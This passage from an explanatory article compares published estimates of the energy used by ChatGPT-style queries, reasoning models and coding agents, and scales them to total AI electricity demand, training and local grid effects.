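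The AI Energy Score, a public ranking of open models from Hugging Face and Salesforce, has a similar limitation by design. It tests models on H100s one query at a time, which makes them easy to compare but leaves most of the chip's computing capacity unused. Its result for Llama 3.1 70B is 1.72 Wh, though the table in Luccioni and colleagues lists that value under Llama 3 70B. ML.ENERGY, which batches queries as a commercial service would, measured 0.04 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B in version 3.0 of its benchmark. Both results cover only GPU energy and use 16-bit arithmetic.

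Batching may not explain all of that fortyfold difference, since the prompts and the software also differ. Elsworth and colleagues compared the same AI Energy Score result with another published measurement of the model and found only a sixfold gap. But figures from such non-production setups clearly overstate the energy use of large services, by a factor of 4 to 20 according to an estimate by Oviedo and colleagues. The unbatched figures are still appropriate for a person or company running a large model on their own server for one user at a time.

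### How much the agreement is worth

Per token, Epoch AI's estimate is the lowest of the three by a factor of about two. The per-query estimates look closer together because Epoch AI deliberately assumed a long answer of 500 output tokens, while Microsoft's and Jegham's figures are for about 300. For a 500-token answer, Microsoft's median would scale to about 0.5 Wh and Jegham's figure to about 0.65 Wh. For a 300-token answer, Epoch AI's formula would give 0.18 Wh (own calculations).

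The later figures don't show that Epoch AI's estimate was too low by a factor of two, because Jegham's small batch inflates the energy per token, and Microsoft's set of models includes Llama 3.1 405B, which uses four times as many active parameters as Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4o. We can't tell from these figures whether a typical GPT-4o query uses, say, 0.2 or 0.6 Wh. They are much better evidence against 3 Wh, since none of the adjustments above, taken singly, brings any of the four figures to even 1 Wh.

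The comparison also depends on when energy use was measured. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Multiplying the May 2025 figure of 0.24 Wh by 33 gives nearly 8 Wh for May 2024, over twice what de Vries had estimated for ChatGPT a year earlier. A high figure for an early chatbot was therefore not absurd, but Google's numbers don't support de Vries's assumption of 1,500-word answers.

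The researchers attribute a factor of 23 to improvements in the models and a factor of 1.4 to better use of the machines. Their definition of the median may also have contributed to the measured decline. If Google moved most users from a large model to a small one during the year, the whole difference between the two models would count as a saving, even if neither had become more efficient. If the decline had been steady, the Gemini figure for February 2025, when Epoch AI published its estimate, would have been about 0.6 Wh (own calculation), so a difference of three months can change the figure as much as the choice between two methods.

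### The dispute over disclosure

OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing its measurements. Luccioni and colleagues argue that companies' silence allows poor estimates to spread, and that the industry has become more secretive. They examined 754 notable AI models released from 2010 to early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022, then dropped sharply as companies turned to commercial, closed models.

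They also looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of its tokens went through models with no environmental disclosure, and 2% through models with direct disclosure. These percentages don't apply to the general public, because OpenRouter's customers are not typical chatbot users. However, ChatGPT's users had no better information.

Luccioni and colleagues want developers to measure energy at each stage, from training to use, and to publish the results with the hardware, location and uncertainty. They want corporate customers to demand this data in their contracts and governments to require it by law. They reject the usual defense of secrecy, competition, because food companies compete while listing their ingredients. Epoch AI also asked for data from OpenAI. It accepted that trade secrets might make disclosure difficult, but thought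 that exaggerated public beliefs about energy use hurt the developers themselves. Elsworth and colleagues suggest that the lack of agreement on what a measurement should include is another obstacle.

Google's paper is the most detailed answer to these demands so far, but it covers only the use of a model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which grades companies on what they publish, lists Google and OpenAI among ten companies that disclose none of the key information on the environmental impact of building their models.

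OpenAI has not replaced Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh with anything better documented. Fortune (2026) pointed out in February that the figure predates GPT-5 and its successors. When Altman returned to the subject on a podcast that September, he talked about water. He claimed that 38,000 queries use as much water as growing one California almond, but admitted that the number might not be exact (Kanchwala, *Sam Altman Defends ChatGPT's Water Use*).

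OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), a page for teachers and students, says that energy benchmarks for the company's proprietary models "aren't yet published". That wording remained after an update in June 2026. For ChatGPT's energy use, the page cites Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o, so it isn't independent confirmation of that estimate.

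## Applying the figure to heavier queries and to total demand

The 0.3 Wh estimate covers a short typed question and a 500-token answer from GPT-4o. People also use language models to read whole reports, solve hard problems and write software. These tasks can take from a few times to hundreds of times as much energy. Even if such queries are a small share of the total, they can use most of the energy, so multiplying 0.3 Wh by the number of queries can greatly underestimate total demand.

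### Long inputs

Prefill, the stage in which the model processes the input, involves two kinds of computation. The first grows in proportion to the input's length, because every input token passes through the model's active parameters, just as an output token does. The second is attention, which relates each token to the others. It grows with the square of the input's length, because twice as many tokens form four times as many pairs.

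Epoch AI estimates that a query with 10,000 input tokens, the length of a long magazine article, uses 2.4 to 2.5 Wh, including a 500-token answer. A query with 100,000 input tokens, or roughly 200 pages, uses about 40 Wh, so ten times the input takes about 16 times the energy. If the energy for processing input has one part that grows in proportion to input length and another, from attention, that grows with its square, these estimates imply that attention accounts for about a tenth of that energy at 10,000 tokens and about half at 100,000 (own calculation).

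The formula for output tokens gives about 0.6 mWh per token. At that rate, 10,000 input tokens would use about 6 Wh, more than twice the published 2.4 Wh. Epoch AI therefore seems to have assumed better compute utilization in prefill, which is reasonable because prefill processes tokens in parallel. Reaching 2.4 Wh requires a utilization of about 30% at the formula's power draw, or about 45% if the hardware runs at full power (own calculation). Epoch AI gives 30 to 50% as the usual range for training, which also processes many tokens in parallel.

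The model stores the intermediate results of prefill in memory, in the KV cache. When the user asks a follow-up question about the same document, the model reads those results back instead of computing them again. Ten questions about a 200-page document would use about 43 Wh instead of 400 Wh (own calculation), as long as the operator keeps the cache. Reading the cache also takes some energy, so each output token uses a little more in a long conversation.

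The 40 Wh figure may be too high. If energy use grew with the square of input length, an input of a million tokens would use around 100 times as much energy as one of 100,000. Google has offered million-token inputs since Gemini 1.5, so Epoch AI concludes that Google almost certainly found a more efficient method. Epoch AI doesn't know whether OpenAI uses one.

Jegham and colleagues, who worked from GPT-4o's speed, also arrive at a lower figure, 1.8 Wh for 10,000 input and 1,500 output tokens, compared with about 3 Wh using Epoch AI's numbers (own calculation). But they attribute only an eighth of a server to each query, even during prefill, when one long input can keep the chips busy by itself. Their method therefore probably understates the energy use of long inputs.

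### Reasoning models

Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI hides most of this text from users, but generating it takes energy like any other output. Josh You also ran the five questions from his GPT-4o test on OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o1, using the API, which reports the number of hidden tokens. On average, o3-mini generated 1,374 tokens and o1 generated 1,392, about 2.5 times GPT-4o's 540. DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, averaged 1,794.

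The sample is small, and a query's energy use depends on the energy per token as well as the number of tokens. OpenAI charged 44% as much per token for o3-mini as for GPT-4o. If energy per token were proportional to price, an o3-mini answer would use only about a tenth more energy than a GPT-4o answer (own calculation). Epoch AI left open whether o3-mini queries used more or less energy than GPT-4o queries, but thought o1 queries most likely used more.

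Harder problems lead to much longer outputs. Oviedo and colleagues simulated queries with a median of 5,000 output tokens and got a median of 3.91 Wh, with half of the queries between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 alone was 10.6 Wh. Epoch AI's formula for GPT-4o gives 2.9 Wh for the same length. The simulated figures are probably somewhat low, because the simulation holds the model's speed constant beyond 4,000 tokens, while real systems often slow down as the text grows.

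Newer chips lower the result considerably. The ML.ENERGY benchmark measured 7.45 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's B200 chips, with outputs averaging 11,287 tokens. Oviedo and colleagues convert this to 20.9 Wh on the older H100.

Jegham and colleagues have the highest estimates. Two of the three prompt sizes they tested, the shortest and the longest, show that a reasoning model can use a lot of energy even on a short question:

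| Model | 100 tokens in, 300 out | 10,000 tokens in, 1,500 out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.42 Wh | 1.8 Wh |
| o3-mini | 0.85 Wh | 2.9 Wh |
| o1 | 4.4 Wh | 17.5 Wh |
| o3 | 7.0 Wh | 39.2 Wh |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 Wh | 33.6 Wh |

The 39 Wh estimate for o3 has a standard deviation of 20 Wh and is probably too high, because the researchers assumed a small batch. I trust the table more for the gap between GPT-4o and o3 than for either model's exact figure.

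### Coding agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a file search or a command line. After each step, the software sends the model the whole history again with the new result, so one instruction from the user can trigger dozens of long requests to the model. The definition of a query as one message and one response therefore doesn't fit agents.

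In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, the software developer Simon Couch (2026) estimates that his median session with Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, used 41 Wh, as much as about 140 typical ChatGPT queries. The median session involved 592,439 tokens and 24 requests to the model, only five of which were messages he had typed. He often ran two or three sessions at once, and he estimates that his median day used 1,300 Wh.

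The token counts come from Claude Code's logs, but the energy per token is an extrapolation from Epoch AI's GPT-4o estimate. Couch started from Epoch AI's figure of 40 Wh for a 100,000-token input. He assumed that an output token takes five times as much energy as an input token, because Anthropic charges five times as much for it. This gave 390 Wh per million input tokens and 1,950 Wh per million output tokens. He assumed a tenth of the input rate for tokens read from the cache, again based on Anthropic's prices.

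Couch calls this "napkin math" and chose the 100,000-token case to be pessimistic. If he had started from the 10,000-token case, every rate would be about half as high and the session would use about 21 Wh (own calculation). He also applied an estimate for GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, a newer and probably larger model.

Josh You suggested checking the result against Anthropic's revenue. Couch's usage cost about $17.50 a day, which works out to roughly 75 Wh per dollar. At annual revenue of about $10 billion, that rate implies about 85 MW for all of Anthropic's inference. Josh You's estimate was more than 80 MW. Because that is a lower bound, the check is some evidence that Couch's rates aren't far too high, but they could still be too low.

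In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink in August 2026, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather counted 1,138 of his prompts to Claude Code over eight weeks, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. He estimates about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh, and about 600 Wh for his median session. The session estimate is 15 times Couch's, but Hausfather's median session also processed about 17 times as many tokens. The two estimates of energy per token are therefore close, though one of Hausfather's three methods was Couch's.

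Cache reads made up 96% of Hausfather's tokens, and the model's output about 0.4%. His result therefore depends heavily on how much energy a cache read takes, which no AI company has published. He assumed that a cache read takes 10% as much energy per token as fresh input, and also tested 1% and 25%.

The 0.3 Wh figure is the wrong starting point for estimating an agent's energy use, even per model call. Couch's session averaged 1.7 Wh per call and Hausfather's usage about 12 Wh (own calculation). Yet *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, starts from 0.2 Wh per chatbot request for a scenario in which a billion people have ten agents each.

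### From one query to a billion a day

ChatGPT's users sent about a billion messages a day when Epoch AI made its estimate. At 0.3 Wh each, that is 0.3 GWh a day, or an average of 12.5 MW. This total is correct only if 0.3 Wh is the mean for all messages, but Epoch AI estimated it for one kind of message. If 1% of messages included a 100,000-token document, at 40 Wh each, they would add 0.4 Wh to the mean and more than double the total (own calculation).

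Multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries gives the wrong total even when every query is an ordinary one. Oviedo and colleagues found a median of 0.31 Wh, which would suggest 0.31 GWh for a billion queries, but their own total is 0.73 GWh. About a third of the gap arises because a minority of long answers raises the mean above the median. In the simulation, half of the answers are shorter than 300 tokens, but the mean length is about 430, which alone would raise 0.31 Wh to about 0.44 Wh. Differences between the three simulated models raise the mean further, to about 0.56 Wh per query (own calculations). The rest of the gap comes from the 31% that the researchers add to their totals for spare capacity and networking.

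They also modeled a day on which a tenth of the queries are long, with a median of 5,000 output tokens. Total energy use rises to 1.7 GWh. This implies that the long queries average about 8 Wh each, twice their median energy use, and account for about 60% of the total (own calculation).

| A billion queries a day | Energy per day | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 Wh each, Epoch AI | 0.3 GWh | 12.5 MW |
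| Ordinary queries, Oviedo and colleagues | 0.73 GWh | 30 MW |
| The same with 10% long queries | 1.7 GWh | 71 MW |
| With 10% long queries and expected efficiency gains | 0.8 GWh | 33 MW |

The last row assumes that better models, software and chips cut the energy per query by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Such gains would almost completely offset the long queries, as long as their share stays at a tenth.

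Jegham and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would use 0.39 to 0.46 TWh in 2025, more electricity than 35,000 US homes use in a year. They assumed 772 billion queries, a fifth of them with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Dividing the total by the number of queries gives 0.51 to 0.60 Wh per query, well above their estimate of 0.42 Wh for a short query. The total is also uncertain because the number of queries is projected from ChatGPT's growth in early 2025.

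### Training and chip manufacture

The 0.3 Wh figure also excludes the energy used to train the model. According to Epoch AI, training runs for models comparable to GPT-4o drew 20 to 25 MW for about three months. That is 43 to 54 GWh, as much as a billion messages a day would use in five to six months. GPT-4o had been available for nine months when Epoch AI published its estimate. Dividing the training energy among a billion messages a day over those nine months would add 0.16 to 0.20 Wh per message, and the addition would shrink if the model stayed in use longer (own calculations).

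Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, reports that companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on the final training run. At OpenAI and two Chinese developers, final runs made up less than a quarter of spending on research computing. Development could therefore add more energy per message than the 0.3 Wh used for inference, although some of that research also benefits later models.

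Ostrovsky's figure of about 0.6 Wh per message, updated in July 2026, includes a share of development energy, but the overview doesn't say how large that share is. The figure also describes the free chatbots of 2026, so its difference from 0.3 Wh doesn't measure the development share or show that chatbots have become less efficient.

Chip manufacture probably matters less than training. For BLOOM, the open model from the previous sections, making the hardware emitted 11.2 tonnes of CO2, and training emitted 24.7 tonnes. But BLOOM's developers trained it on French electricity, which is 5 to 10 times cleaner than most countries'. If the factories ran on typical, dirtier power, manufacturing took about 5 to 9% as much energy as training (own calculation).

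Epoch AI also looked at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. TSMC used an average of 2.7 GW in 2023, roughly what a year's output of AI chips draws in operation. However, TSMC used much of that power to make other kinds of chips, and an AI chip runs for several years. The figure is only a rough guide because it excludes the memory and other server parts that other companies make.

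A country planning its power supply has to count the energy used in training, but someone deciding whether to send one more message can ignore it. A model doesn't wear out with use, so the extra message doesn't cause any training.

### Individual use and total demand in the public debate

Josh You made the same distinction in his original post. He found that one more chatbot query uses little electricity compared with ordinary electricity use, but he didn't dismiss concerns about AI's total consumption. He noted that, by some estimates, AI could use about 10% of US electricity by 2030, up from about 0.3% in 2024.

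Writers who want to reassure individual users have relied on the first half of that argument. Hannah Ritchie, a data researcher at Our World in Data, calculates in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?* (2025) that 100 queries a day would make up 0.3% of the average Briton's electricity use and 0.1% of the average American's. She had reached the same conclusion earlier that year using 3 Wh per query, so her case doesn't depend on the lower figure. Masley argues in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment* that the climate movement has limited time and should spend it on power plants, driving and meat. Both writers expect AI's growth to cause problems, Ritchie mainly for local grids.

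The reassurance doesn't extend to heavy users of agents, as Ritchie has since pointed out. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, she imagines someone who gives an agent 24 tasks a day at 100 Wh each, using 2.4 kWh in total, or about 7% of the average American's electricity. Her 100 Wh is twice the 50 Wh that the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) gives for the chips alone in an agentic task with reasoning. The IEA derived that figure from the AI Energy Score's unbatched tests, so it is probably too high for a large service. But Hausfather estimated 3 kWh a day from his logs, so Ritchie's example is plausible.

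Critics of the per-query figure mostly accept it but dispute its relevance. Hausfather considers the published chatbot numbers "basically right" but thinks they describe less and less of how people use AI. The IEA's arithmetic supports his view. Ten billion queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each would use about 3.6 TWh a year, and Ritchie compares this with the 155 TWh that AI-focused data centers used in 2025. Text queries would account for only about 2% of that total. The rest presumably goes to training, video, agents, business software and the AI built into search and social media, but companies don't publish a breakdown. The 155 TWh figure doesn't depend on query counts, since the IEA modeled it from server shipments.

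Many of the critics also expect a rebound effect, in which cheaper AI leads people to use so much more of it that total energy consumption rises. Jegham and colleagues and the IEA both make this argument. The Climate Brink points out that AI chips have become about 150 times as efficient since 2016 without any fall in AI's energy use. Efficiency therefore hasn't kept the total down, but this doesn't show how much of the growth it caused, since demand would have grown anyway as the models improved. Oviedo and colleagues accept that a rebound is possible but cite earlier forecasts that ignored efficiency. One forecast from 1999 was that the internet could use half of US electricity by 2010, the year data centers' share peaked at around 2%.

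Local effects are harder to offset with efficiency, and a per-query average can't show them. Data centers used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025 but as much as 20 to 30% in the regions where they cluster, according to the IEA. In Memphis, levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked near an xAI data center after the company installed gas turbines. The evidence on electricity prices is mixed. Ostrovsky cites a finding that states with many data centers often had smaller price increases than the US average between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in early 2026, and a market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to the construction of data centers.

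In 2026, Epoch AI still says that a single chatbot message uses little energy. According to Ostrovsky, a US household would have to send more than 400 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use. In mid-2026, AI as a whole drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State at peak demand, and used a few percent of US electricity.

Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centers alone could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Drawing that much power constantly, they would use almost 880 TWh a year (own calculation), more than a fifth of current US consumption. The IEA expects all the world's data centers, including those not used for AI, to use 950 TWh in 2030, because shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections will slow construction.
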